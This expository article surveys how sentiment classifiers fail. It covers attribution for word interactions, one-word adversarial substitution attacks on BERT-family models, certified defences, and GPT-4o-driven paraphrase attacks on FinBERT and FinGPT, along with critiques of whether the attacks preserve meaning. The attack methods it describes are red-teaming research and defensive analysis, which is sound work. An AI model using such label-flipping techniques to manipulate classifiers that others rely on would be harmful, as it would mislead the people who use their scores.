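"Not good" is difficult to score word by word because the two words have a joint effect that must be split into two separate numbers. Interaction methods give the pair its own number. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that negation in a sentiment network should appear as an interaction between the negator and the word it modifies, and that a network without this interaction needs fixing. By the earlier calculation, "not good" divides into −0.5 for "not", +2.0 for "good" and −3.0 for the pair. "Good" then has the positive value a reader would expect, and the negative label comes from the pair.

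Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, extends integrated gradients to pairs. A word's integrated gradient is itself a quantity that depends on the other words, so the method applies integrated gradients to it a second time:

Γᵢⱼ = φⱼ(φᵢ)

The result is the part of word i's attribution that depends on word j. The values for all pairs, plus a remainder for each word alone, sum to f(x) − f(baseline).

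Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on "this movie was not bad". A fine-tuned DistilBERT labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network trained from scratch labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" counted as negative. The simpler network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", and showed little sign of combining "not" with "bad". In another review, "painfully" had a large positive interaction with "funny" in DistilBERT. These examples explain a right and a wrong label better than single-word scores would, but they do not measure how often the method gives a correct account.

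Interaction methods still need a convention for dividing the score. For the invented function f = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab, Integrated Hessians gives −1.25 for "not" alone, +1.25 for "good" alone, and −0.75 for the pair in each direction. The total is still −1.5, but the pair gets only half of the −3.0 it has in the direct calculation, and the other half goes to the single words. Because the size of an interaction depends on the convention, its sign is safer to interpret.

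The number of word groups to score also grows quickly with group size. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, too many to colour legibly, and 1,140 groups of three. "Not very good" involves three words, so a method limited to pairs must divide their joint effect among "not very", "very good" and "not good". For a single suspected pair, the direct calculation needs only four runs of the classifier: one on the full text, one with each of the two words removed in turn, and one with both removed.

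## Changing one word that should not matter

A word's attribution does not predict which replacement will flip the label, so researchers search for such replacements directly. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changed the label to positive when "film" became "films". Both versions give the same advice, so this is over-sensitivity. Researchers call a text altered to cause such an error an adversarial example, and a program that searches for such texts an attack.

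An average test replaces a word with a random synonym and records how often the label changes. A company that averages thousands of reviews mostly needs this test, because random label changes tend to cancel out. A worst-case test checks whether any single replacement that keeps the meaning can change the label. Anyone who suspects that writers adjust their wording to get a better score needs this test, because a writer has to find only one replacement that works.

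### How rare flips add up

Suppose each candidate replacement flips the label with probability p, independently of the others. With m candidates, the probability that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)^m

A 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has 100 candidates.

| Flip probability per candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 300 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
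| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% |

A classifier whose label stays the same for 99% of random synonym replacements could therefore still have a replacement that changes the label in most sentences. This assumes that replacements change the label independently, which is unrealistic because many words can flip a sentence near the decision boundary and few can flip one far from it. If 1% of sentences flipped with every candidate and the rest with none, the average and worst-case rates would both be 1%. With or without independence, the share of sentences with at least one replacement that flips the label lies between p and m × p, where p is the average flip rate and m is the number of candidates per sentence.

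If the list of synonyms is short, running all 100 versions shows whether any one-word change flips the label. Attacks need a search because texts and synonym lists are often long and most attacks can replace several words. They typically rank the words by importance, try replacements for the top word, discard those that fail automatic checks of similarity or grammar, and move to the next word until the label flips.

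### Single Word Change is All You Need

Many attacks that are allowed to change several words succeed after changing only one. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) counted how often this happened with three existing attacks on BERT. The success rate is the share of correctly labelled sentences whose label the attack flipped.

| Attack | Success rate, film reviews | One-word share of successes, film reviews | One-word share of successes, news |
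|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 35.8% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 38.6% |

CLARE thus flipped about 60% of the film-review sentences with a single change.

Xu and colleagues then defined two measures. For a word w, κ(w) is the share of correctly labelled sentences whose label flips when w replaces some word in them. The robustness of the whole classifier, ρ, is one minus the average of κ over the vocabulary:

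ρ = 1 − average κ(w)

Testing every word at every position of the film-review sentences took 115 hours on a graphics processor. It gave a ρ of 83.8%, so the average word could flip 16.2% of the sentences. Of the roughly 30,000 words, 95% could each flip at least 12.4%. The sentences average 32 words, which gave each word about 32 chances to flip a sentence. If those chances were independent and equal, a word would have only about a 0.55% chance of flipping the sentence at any one position.

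Neither measure takes into account whether the new word changes the sentence's meaning. Replacing "great" with "terrible" should change the label, but the change still counts against the classifier. A classifier with a ρ of 100% would therefore be one whose labels no single-word replacement could change. ρ is useful for comparing two classifiers, but it is not an error rate.

The team's own attack does check similarity, counting a flip only if an automatic similarity score exceeds 0.8. It tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position and favours versions that read fluently and resemble the original. Xu and colleagues ran it on BERT and DistilBERT, using two datasets of film-review sentences (MR and SST2), one of news topics and one of hate speech. It succeeded on at least 73% of the correctly labelled texts in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In four of them, it beat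 the best attack that could change several words.

Changing one word fooled BERT on MR in 93.5% of cases, and human annotators judged that 93% of the altered sentences kept their original label. If the annotated sample was typical, the change fooled BERT without changing the label for people in about 87% of cases. This is strong evidence of over-sensitivity, but the replacements did not have to be synonyms, and a sentence can keep its label even when its meaning changes. Annotators rated the altered sentences 4.02 out of 5 for similarity to the originals and 3.48 for fluency.

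To defend a classifier, the researchers trained it further on sentences that had one word replaced but kept their original label. They chose many of the replacements by using gradients to estimate which would be most harmful.

| Classifier and film-review set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 87.7% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
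| BERT, SST2 | 80.6% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| DistilBERT, MR | 85.9% | 85.1% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 78.7% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 73.0% |

Across all four datasets, the success rate fell by an average of 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT. On the two sentiment datasets alone, it fell by 22.5 points for BERT and about 6 for DistilBERT, so much of the gain came from the news and hate speech datasets. The improvement also carried over poorly to new sentences. For BERT on MR, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences.

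### Word-level attacks in 2025

Newer attacks mainly reduce the number of queries needed. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, compile a dictionary of word swaps that flipped labels in earlier attacks, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", and try the most effective ones first. Their attack flipped a BERT classifier's labels on 99.7% of film reviews, with an average of 27 queries. It changed 5.35% of the words, which would be about 11 in a 200-word review, so the result does not measure one-word changes. The classifier was trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made its labels easier to flip.

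The harmful swaps were partly specific to each network. As a defence, Enhos and colleagues reverse any swap in a text that is listed in a dictionary of harmful swaps, then take a majority vote over the resulting versions. With this defence, a simpler network was 90.5% accurate on unaltered reviews when the dictionary came from that network, but only 62.3% accurate when it came from BERT.

Prompted language models are vulnerable too. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack guided by the confidence that a model reports with its label. In one example, Llama 3 8B changed its label for a film-review sentence from positive to negative after the attack replaced two words. The attack succeeded more often when it could replace more words and choose from more synonyms for each, as expected from the arithmetic above. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and the example is little evidence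 of how often the largest current models would fail.

### Proving that no replacement flips the label

A failed search for word replacements that change a classifier's output does not prove that none exist. Checking every combination is rarely possible, because a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The median film review in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) has 10³¹.

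Jia and colleagues calculate a range that must contain the logit of every version:

1. For each word, they collect the vectors of the word and its allowed replacements, and record the lowest and highest value of each number in those vectors.
2. They pass these ranges through the network. Each layer's calculation turns the lowest and highest possible inputs into the lowest and highest possible outputs.
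3. If every logit in the final range gives the correct label, no combination of replacements can flip it. The text is then certified.

Suppose a simple classifier computes its logit by adding three contributions, and word replacements can move the first between 1.2 and 2.0, the second between −0.1 and 0.2, and the third between −0.2 and 0.1. The logit then lies between 0.9 and 2.3. Because it is always above zero, the label is positive for every combination of replacements, and there is no need to test each one.

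A text can fail this test and still be safe, because the ranges include inputs that match no real word. For example, if two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the logit is x + y − 0.5, both words give 0.5. But the ranges also include (0, 0), which gives −0.5, so the method cannot certify the text. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow as well as to predict the right label.

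The table gives results for one type of network on IMDb film reviews. The share of reviews that the network labels correctly in every version is at least the certified share and at most the accuracy under attack, since a better attack might find more errors.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
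| With narrow ranges | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The third network's true worst-case accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. If we accept the attack results as they stand, the certified network would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 11% of incoming reviews were adversarial. It is therefore a poor choice for a company that scores ordinary reviews.

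Many of the ordinary network's errors took several word changes, but some took very few. It switched its label for one review from negative to positive when "found" became "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". The certified network's remaining errors involved changes to only a couple of words, and most occurred on reviews it had not classified confidently before the changes.

### Certificates that cover too much

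Later work includes a different kind of proof, which relies on random selections of words. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to language models. The method keeps s of a text's n words at random, obtains a label based on those words, and repeats this many times. The majority label is the result. If someone replaces d words, the probability that a selection contains none of them is

C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

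where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For one replaced word this equals 1 − s/n. If the method keeps 5 words out of 20, a replacement can affect only 25% of the votes. A label with more than 75% of the votes therefore cannot lose its majority.

This basic argument places no limit on the new word, so the guarantee would cover replacing "good" with "terrible" as well as with "fine". *CluCERT* adds a factor for how stable predictions are when the meaning stays the same. The problem is clearer in *CERT-ED* (2024), which deletes words at random and certifies a label against a limited number of edits. If "The service in Denver was good" had a certificate for one inserted word, the label would have to stay positive for "The service in Denver was not good", so the certificate would prove that the classifier makes an error.

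*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) return to lists of synonyms and aim to guarantee that no combination of substitutions changes the label. Both define a word's synonyms as the words nearest to it in a space of word vectors, so the value of the guarantee depends on how well those words match its meaning.

### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

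Jia and colleagues illustrate their method by replacing "best" with "better", "made" with "delivered" and "films" with "movies". Changing "films" to "movies" doesn't affect the sentiment, but "better" is weaker praise than "best". That swap should usually leave the label unchanged, so it is a fair test of labels, but it should slightly lower a sentiment score. If every strong word in a review were replaced with a weaker one, the review might deserve a different label. Training a classifier to keep its label through all such changes could make it not sensitive enough to the strength of praise, although Jia and colleagues did not test for this.

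Small differences can also accumulate. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, then neighbours of neighbours, and so on. This put 19,122 of 50,000 words in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allow each word to be replaced only once, by a neighbour of the original word.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, and 75% were synonyms in a different sense. "Urge", for example, is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences but not in "I highly recommend it". Lists based on word vectors did worse, with an average of only 1.2 WordNet synonyms, in any sense, among the 30 nearest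 words. These figures probably exaggerate the problem because the texts were news articles and WordNet may omit acceptable replacements.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the threshold. They then tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar until its changes scored close to or above 4.

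| Reviews | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the original successes depended on loose limits. One change turned "riveting" into "baffling", which does not preserve the praise. The remaining 5% to 14% include genuine errors, such as one caused by changing "film" to "films", and a different search might have found more.

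In a larger check, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read texts from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. They gave the original label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. People also misjudge some unaltered texts, so the attacks don't account for all of the 28% disagreement on altered ones. If readers misjudge both kinds of text equally often, about 22% of the altered texts had really changed sentiment.

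The results for individual attacks are hard to reconcile:

| Attack | Original label kept, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Original label kept, Xu and colleagues (MR) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 69% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 83% |

The two studies rank the attacks in opposite order, but they used different mixes of reviews and different procedures, so their percentages depend on more than the attack itself. Enhos and colleagues report a higher figure for their own attack, 95.6%, based on five English teachers who each labelled 100 texts. The teachers often called the texts clunky or unnatural and rated their similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5.

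A search for flips also favours bad synonyms. Suppose 1% of candidate synonyms change the sentiment, and these flip the label half the time, while the other 99% are harmless and flip it 0.5% of the time. The bad 1% then cause about half of all flips. *Double Perturbation* (2021) provides evidence of this effect. People judged the sentiment unchanged after a synonym swap in 85% of original sentences, but in only 71% of the constructed sentences where the swap flipped the classifier's label. People therefore need to check the successful flips in a worst-case test, because a random sample from the synonym list will have a much smaller share of bad synonyms.

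### Names and identity words

Swapping names, such as Denver for Boston, avoids most of these disputes. Exceptions include "He sings like Pavarotti", where the name is the praise. In the CheckList tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, changing a place name altered RoBERTa's prediction for 6.4% of tweets and that of Google's service for 20.8%. Changing a person's name altered the prediction for 2.4% to 15.1% of tweets, depending on the system.

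A high flip rate doesn't by itself show bias. Suppose one classifier changes its label on 10 of 100 name pairs, five in each direction. It is unreliable, but it favours neither group of names. Another classifier scores sentences 0.02 lower when they contain a name from one group. It may flip almost no labels, but the error remains when scores are averaged. Tests for bias therefore compare average scores between groups as well as counting flips.

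Kiritchenko and Mohammad made this comparison in 2018, in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred and Nineteen Automatic Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They generated 8,640 English sentences from templates such as "(person) feels angry", replacing "(person)" with "he" or "she", phrases such as "my sister", or first names associated with African Americans or European Americans. The 219 systems, which had entered a contest on emotion in tweets, scored each sentence for sentiment or for the intensity of an emotion.

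More than 75% of the systems tended to give higher scores to sentences about one gender or race. The average differences were below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some systems had differences as large as 0.34. A gap of 0.03 rarely matters for one review, but it could change which of two groups scores higher when their real averages are close.

Identity words can have a larger effect. The commercial services tested in CheckList always labeled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always labeled them negative when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", but positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". BERT's lack of neutral training examples helps explain why it predicted positive or negative rather than neutral, but not why the prediction depended on the group.

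The contest systems predate BERT and the commercial results date from 2019, so none of these figures describes a current language model. If a prompted model rates sentences from −5 to 5, a gap of 3% of the range is 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a tester would need 23 runs for each version of the sentence to detect that gap, according to the formula used for hedged rewrites.

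## Rewording a whole sentence without changing its meaning

A paraphrase can change the verb, word order and sentence structure together, so it offers many more ways to change a sentiment score than swapping one word. Some of the best recent measurements come from financial text, where companies have a motive to reword bad results. In 2023, Leippold used GPT-3 to reword negative financial sentences, and the rewrites fooled dictionary methods but not classifiers built on BERT. In *Battle of Transformers* (2024; published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026), Turetken and Leippold tested rewrites designed to fool trained classifiers.

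The researchers attacked two models that label financial sentences positive, neutral or negative. FinBERT is a version of BERT adapted to financial text, and FinGPT is a language model fine-tuned for several financial tasks. The test sentences came from three public datasets: Financial PhraseBank (sentences about companies and the economy), Twitter Financial News Sentiment, and SEntFiN (financial news).

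### How the attack chooses a paraphrase

The attack relies on embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and a good model gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. A review of the paper by tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
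2. The attack gives each paraphrase a score, which is its similarity to the original according to GPT-4o divided by its similarity according to the target model.
3. GPT-4o checks that the highest-scoring paraphrases keep the sentiment, and the attack tries up to three of them on the target.

Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95 according to GPT-4o and 0.60 according to FinBERT, while another has 0.97 and 0.92. The first scores 1.58 and the second 1.05. The attack ranks the first higher, although GPT-4o rates the second as closer to the original.

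Turetken and Leippold call this a white-box attack, meaning it uses information from inside the target. The review calls it black-box because it needs no gradients. But it does need the target's embeddings, so an attacker who sees only the labels would have to use a similar model to choose paraphrases and hope they also work on the target.

### How often the labels changed

The table gives the figures in tommijohnsen's review. The accuracies are for PhraseBank.

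| Model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, paraphrases | Flip rate, PhraseBank | Flip rate, Twitter | Flip rate, SEntFiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 97.2% | 71.0% | 30% | 54% | 50% |
| FinGPT | 99.2% | 78.5% | 22% | low forties | low forties |

A separate test supports the starting accuracies. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) measured 97.2% for FinBERT and 98.7% for FinGPT on the PhraseBank sentences that all annotators agreed on, and 89.0% and 92.0% on the wider set that at least half agreed on. The attack results for PhraseBank therefore probably cover only its clearest sentences.

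The accuracies after the attack have no such outside check, but they are compatible with the flip rates. FinBERT's accuracy fell by 26.2 points while 30% of its labels changed. Some flips turn a wrong label into a right one, and FinBERT had enough wrong labels at the start to explain the difference between the two figures. The same is true of FinGPT. *Tripping up sentiment indicators*, from a second newsletter, klementoninvesting, puts the typical flip rate at about 40%, close to the average of the six rates in the table.

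The direction of the flips also matters. An earlier master's thesis on the same attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (Can Türetken, 2024), reports mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the thesis codes the labels as −1, 0 and 1, calling a positive sentence negative adds twice as much to the error as calling it neutral.

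According to tommijohnsen, FinBERT's flips between positive and neutral were roughly balanced. It also switched directly from positive to negative in over 20% of cases on PhraseBank, though it is unclear from the review whether that is a share of the flips or of the positive sentences. FinGPT's flips were mostly to neutral. It changed 35% of its positive labels to neutral on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN, while direct switches from positive to negative stayed below 11%.

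The review argues that FinGPT's errors cost a trader less, because a neutral label only cancels a bet, while a negative one reverses it. That is reasonable for single sentences, but errors that shift scores in one direction are worse for anyone who averages scores across many sentences. For example, 50 positive sentences scored 1 and 50 negative sentences scored −1 have an average of 0. If 35% of the positive sentences become neutral, scored 0, and the negative ones stay the same, the average falls to −0.175.

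The attack picks the paraphrases most likely to flip the label, so these figures don't measure how the models handle ordinary rewording. A sentence counts as flipped if just one of its 25 paraphrases changes the label, so a 30% flip rate could mean that as few as 1.2% of all paraphrases do. The review overstates the evidence when it calls these failures the dominant behaviour of such classifiers once the wording differs modestly from the training data.

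### Three weaknesses

Turetken and Leippold also looked at which rewrites succeeded, and the review lists three recurring weaknesses. The first is that the models rely on words that indicate direction, such as "rose" and "up". A paraphrase can replace "rose to" with "reached" or put last year's figure first, so that the reader has to compare two numbers. The models often miss the improvement in sentences like this invented example: "Operating profit reached EUR 566 million, against EUR 515 million a year earlier".

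The review's opening example fits this explanation badly. The review rewords "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", and says that a model can label the second version neutral. That version has two direction words, "increased" and "up", but it omits "10 percent", and that omission may have mattered more.

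The second weakness is that FinBERT can label a sentence positive when a company "narrowed" its net loss but negative when the loss "fell" or "dropped". As with "not", the effect of "fell" depends on the word it goes with, since a fall is bad news for profit but good news for a loss. FinBERT can combine words, so it can learn the difference, but these changes in label suggest that it sometimes behaves as if "fell" had a fixed negative score.

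The third weakness is that one trigger word can override its context. A forecast that sales will "be between" EUR 950 million and EUR 1 billion is neutral, but FinBERT labels it negative when the paraphrase says that sales will "fall between" the two figures. The error is understandable. A person who reads "sales are expected to fall" may also expect a decline until they read the rest of the sentence, so a careful writer would avoid the wording.

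These examples explain particular errors but do not show how common each kind is. Estimating that would require counting both the failures and the similar rewrites that the models handled correctly.

### When two models disagree about distance

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) offers a theory of which sentences' labels such an attack can flip. The target is the classifier under attack, and the proxy is the model used to check whether a paraphrase is still close to the original, as GPT-4o is above. Every rewording moves the sentence's embedding in both models. An attacker wants a rewording that moves the target's embedding a long way but barely moves the proxy's.

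In the theory, a small rewording is a list of numbers, u, that gives the distance moved in each of several possible directions. Two tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, convert u into squared movements:

squared movement in the target ≈ uᵀAu

squared movement in the proxy ≈ uᵀBu

The largest possible ratio between them is

λ* = maximum of uᵀAu / uᵀBu

The largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, λ*, is the largest number λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. If the attacker may move the proxy's embedding by at most η, the target's embedding can move by at most η√λ*.

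An invented example with two independent directions makes this concrete. The middle columns give the squared movements for one unit of rewording.

| Direction | Proxy | Target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing the word order | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| changing the verb | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Here λ* is 9, so the attacker should change the verb. With η = 0.1, the target's embedding can move by 0.1 × √9 = 0.3.

A large movement does not guarantee a flip, because the embedding may move parallel to the boundary between two labels instead of towards it. The classifier's last layer computes a score w·e + b from the embedding e, where the vector w points straight across the boundary and has length 1. The size of the score, γ, is then the distance to the boundary. With three labels, the relevant score is the logit of the correct label minus that of its closest rival. If J is the matrix that converts u into movement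 in the target, so that A = JᵀJ, the largest squared movement across the boundary per unit of squared proxy movement is

S = wᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀw

A flip is possible when

η√S > γ

Dividing both sides by √S gives Z = γ/√S, the distance in the proxy beyond which the label can flip. A sentence with a low Z is fragile, either because it starts near the boundary or because small rewordings move it quickly toward the boundary.

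Suppose that in the example only the movement caused by word order affects the score. Then S is 1, and with η = 0.1 the score can move by at most 0.1. If the sentence is 0.2 from the boundary, its label is safe, even though the embedding can move by 0.3. Since S can never exceed λ*, a sentence is always safe if η√λ* is no larger than γ. As the example shows, a sentence can also be safe when η√λ* is larger than γ.

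Real paraphrases change a sentence in discrete steps, whereas the analysis above assumes small, continuous changes. A large step can move an embedding quite differently from what A and B predict.

### Testing the theory on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari took 200 PhraseBank sentences with unanimous labels and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. Their proxy was a version of Sentence-BERT, a small model for comparing the meanings of sentences. They calculated the matrices in two ways. One blended each word's vector slightly with those of other words, producing inputs that match no actual text. The other used real paraphrases generated with Turetken and Leippold's attack, with a median of 35 per sentence for 185 sentences.

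S was below λ* for every sentence, as it has to be. The median ratio of λ* to S was about 110 with blended words and 30 with real paraphrases. The rewordings that move FinBERT's embedding most therefore move it mainly in directions that do not affect the label, so λ* alone greatly overstates the risk of a flip.

The theory also predicted far more flips than the search found. The table gives the highest share of sentences flipped at any proxy distance tested.

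| Paraphrases tried per sentence | Sentences flipped |
|---|---|
| 4, chosen at random | about 11% |
| 25, chosen at random | about 31% |
| all available | about 39% |
| theoretical prediction | about 97% |

Part of the gap arises because 35 paraphrases cover very few of the possible directions, and the rest because FinBERT's score moves less than the formula predicts when the rewording is large. Every flip that occurred required a larger movement than Z.

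The first row gives a rough estimate of the average case, which the attack results could not. If four random paraphrases flip 11% of sentences, a single one flips between 2.8% and 11%. The flips are also concentrated in certain sentences. If every paraphrase had the same independent chance of causing a flip, then by the formula used earlier for one-word swaps, a flip rate of 11% with four paraphrases would rise to 52% with 25, well above the 31% observed.

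Z was much better at ranking sentences than at predicting the exact distance. In pairs where only one sentence had a paraphrase within the median distance that flipped it, Z was lower for that sentence about 91% of the time. Among sentences that flipped, Z had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest distance that produced a flip. The correlation is less reliable because it covers 184 sentences, while the search flipped only about 39% of 185, or 72, and the paper does not explain the difference. It may include paraphrases beyond the distances allowed in the search.

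A developer could use Z to choose which sentences people should check by hand, but neither Z nor a search that finds no flip can prove that the other sentences are safe. If an attack finds no flip in 100 random sentences, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 3%, but this limit doesn't apply to other attacks. The number of paraphrases needed to cover every direction closely enough grows exponentially with the number of directions.

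### Consistency without accuracy

Even paraphrases that weren't written to fool a classifier can expose its errors. Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools*, compared six tools on five datasets. They distinguished intra-tool inconsistency, where one tool gives different labels to texts with the same meaning, from inter-tool inconsistency, where two tools disagree. They found frequent inconsistencies and concluded that the problem affects word lists, rule-based scorers and trained networks.

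Their opening example has eight tweets about American restrictions on Chinese technology, sorted into three groups so that the tweets in each group have the same meaning. The table counts the results for the four tools they ran on these tweets. RecNN is the recursive network of Socher and colleagues, and SenticNet and SentiWordNet are dictionary-based scorers.

| Tool | Groups given a single label | Tweets labelled as people labelled them |
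|---|---|---|
| RecNN | 1 of 3 | 4 of 8 |
| SenticNet | 2 of 3 | 4 of 8 |
| SentiWordNet | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 |
| VADER | 3 of 3 | 0 of 8 |

VADER was perfectly consistent because it called every tweet neutral, though people judged each one positive or negative. SentiWordNet was right most often but tied for least consistent. Eight tweets are too few to rank the tools, but they show that consistency has to be read alongside accuracy.

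The SentiWordNet scorer wrongly labelled as negative a tweet saying that Donald Trump "softens tone on Chinese investments", which describes an easing of tension. Only "tone" had a nonzero score, −0.125, which gave an average of −0.018 over seven words. Because the average was so close to zero, replacing one word could easily change the label.

If two texts have the same sentiment and a tool labels them differently, at least one label must be wrong, so we can detect an error without knowing the correct label. This doesn't work if the texts differ in sentiment, as some of these tweets arguably do. In one group, China "urges" an end to the crackdown in one tweet and "slams" the United States in another. Both are negative, but the second is harsher, so a tool that returned a graded score should give them different numbers.

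### When the rewrite changes the sentiment

The same doubt applies more strongly to paraphrases written by a language model. If GPT-4o makes a sentence gloomier and FinBERT changes its label from neutral to negative, the new label is correct. Counting that change as an error would exaggerate how over-sensitive FinBERT is.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that such changes are common in longer texts. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with expert feedback on each essay and the students' own revisions. Three language models revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. The models' versions roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative sentiment. They also changed the essays' meaning more than the students' revisions did, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

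One of those grammar corrections reversed a comparison. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The student had also written that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku deleted the hedge "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

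A revision can change a text's score by increasing positive and negative sentiment in the same proportion. Suppose the positive words in a text add up to 6 in VADER and the negative words to −4. The sum is 2 and the final score is 0.46. If a revision doubles both totals by using twice as many sentiment words, the sum becomes 4 and the score rises to 0.72. A scorer that averages the values of the words it finds would give both versions the same score.

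These results do not carry over directly to PhraseBank. An essay leaves much more room for changes than a sentence about operating profit, and the feedback may have prompted some of the changes in the essays. Turetken and Leippold's attack also uses GPT-4o to check each selected paraphrase. But the attack searches for paraphrases that the target treats as very different from the original, and it may select some because their sentiment really changed. Bad paraphrases that the check misses could therefore be overrepresented among those selected, much as a search for one-word flips favours bad synonyms.

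Using GPT-4o both to write the paraphrases and to check them is a weak safeguard. In the test on WhatsApp messages, GPT-4 models gave GPT-4's own rewrites a nearly perfect score for clearly flipping the sentiment, while people were less convinced. A model that treats "fall between" as neutral when it writes a sentence will probably do the same when it checks it.

Similarity between embeddings cannot replace the check either. "Operating profit rose" and "operating profit fell" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding-based proxy may place them close together even though one is good news and the other bad. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's theory, η limits the distance measured by the proxy, and that distance need not match the change in sentiment.

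Human readers can judge whether a paraphrase keeps the sentiment of the original. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes one such check on 41 PhraseBank sentences. Annotators compared each adversarial paraphrase with its original and marked 1 if the sentiment was the same and 0 if it was different. They followed the original PhraseBank instructions, which count a sentence as neutral if its sentiment has no economic or financial relevance. Under these instructions, a cheerful sentence about an office party would be neutral, although it would be positive by everyday standards. The trained models could produce up to 48 adversarial paraphrases for one sentence, so the researchers selected a smaller representative set.

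Seeing the two versions side by side may encourage people to call them the same. A stricter test would have people label originals and paraphrases separately, in random order and without seeing the classifier's labels. It would include paraphrases that flipped the classifier's label and paraphrases that did not. The next table gives invented results for 100 paraphrases.

| | People's label unchanged | People's label changed |
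|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label unchanged | 66 | 4 |
| Classifier's label changed | 21 | 9 |

The flip rate is 30%, but nine of the 30 flips match a real change in sentiment. The classifier was over-sensitive on 21 of the 87 paraphrases that kept the original sentiment, or 24%, and under-sensitive on four of the 13 that changed it, or 31%. A check of only the flipped paraphrases would have found the nine correct responses but missed the four paraphrases where the label should have changed but didn't. Some of the changes in people's labels will be ordinary disagreement between labelers, which the researcher can estimate by having a second group label the originals.

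The size of this correction for FinBERT is uncertain. In the larger human check of word-level attacks, people gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts. If the same share applied here, about 22 percentage points of FinBERT's 30% flip rate on PhraseBank would be real over-sensitivity. More successful attacks may need a similar correction. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 93.4% on financial models such as FinBERT. Their method first searches for harmful tokens and then turns them into fluent text, and either step could change the sentiment.

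Machine rewriting can also change scores when nobody is attacking the classifier. As klementoninvesting points out, language models write more and more financial news, including the summaries at the top of articles. A fund that scores the summary instead of the article measures the sentiment of the rewrite. One defence in tommijohnsen's review is to rewrite every sentence into a standard form before classifying it. This carries the same risk if a language model does the rewriting.
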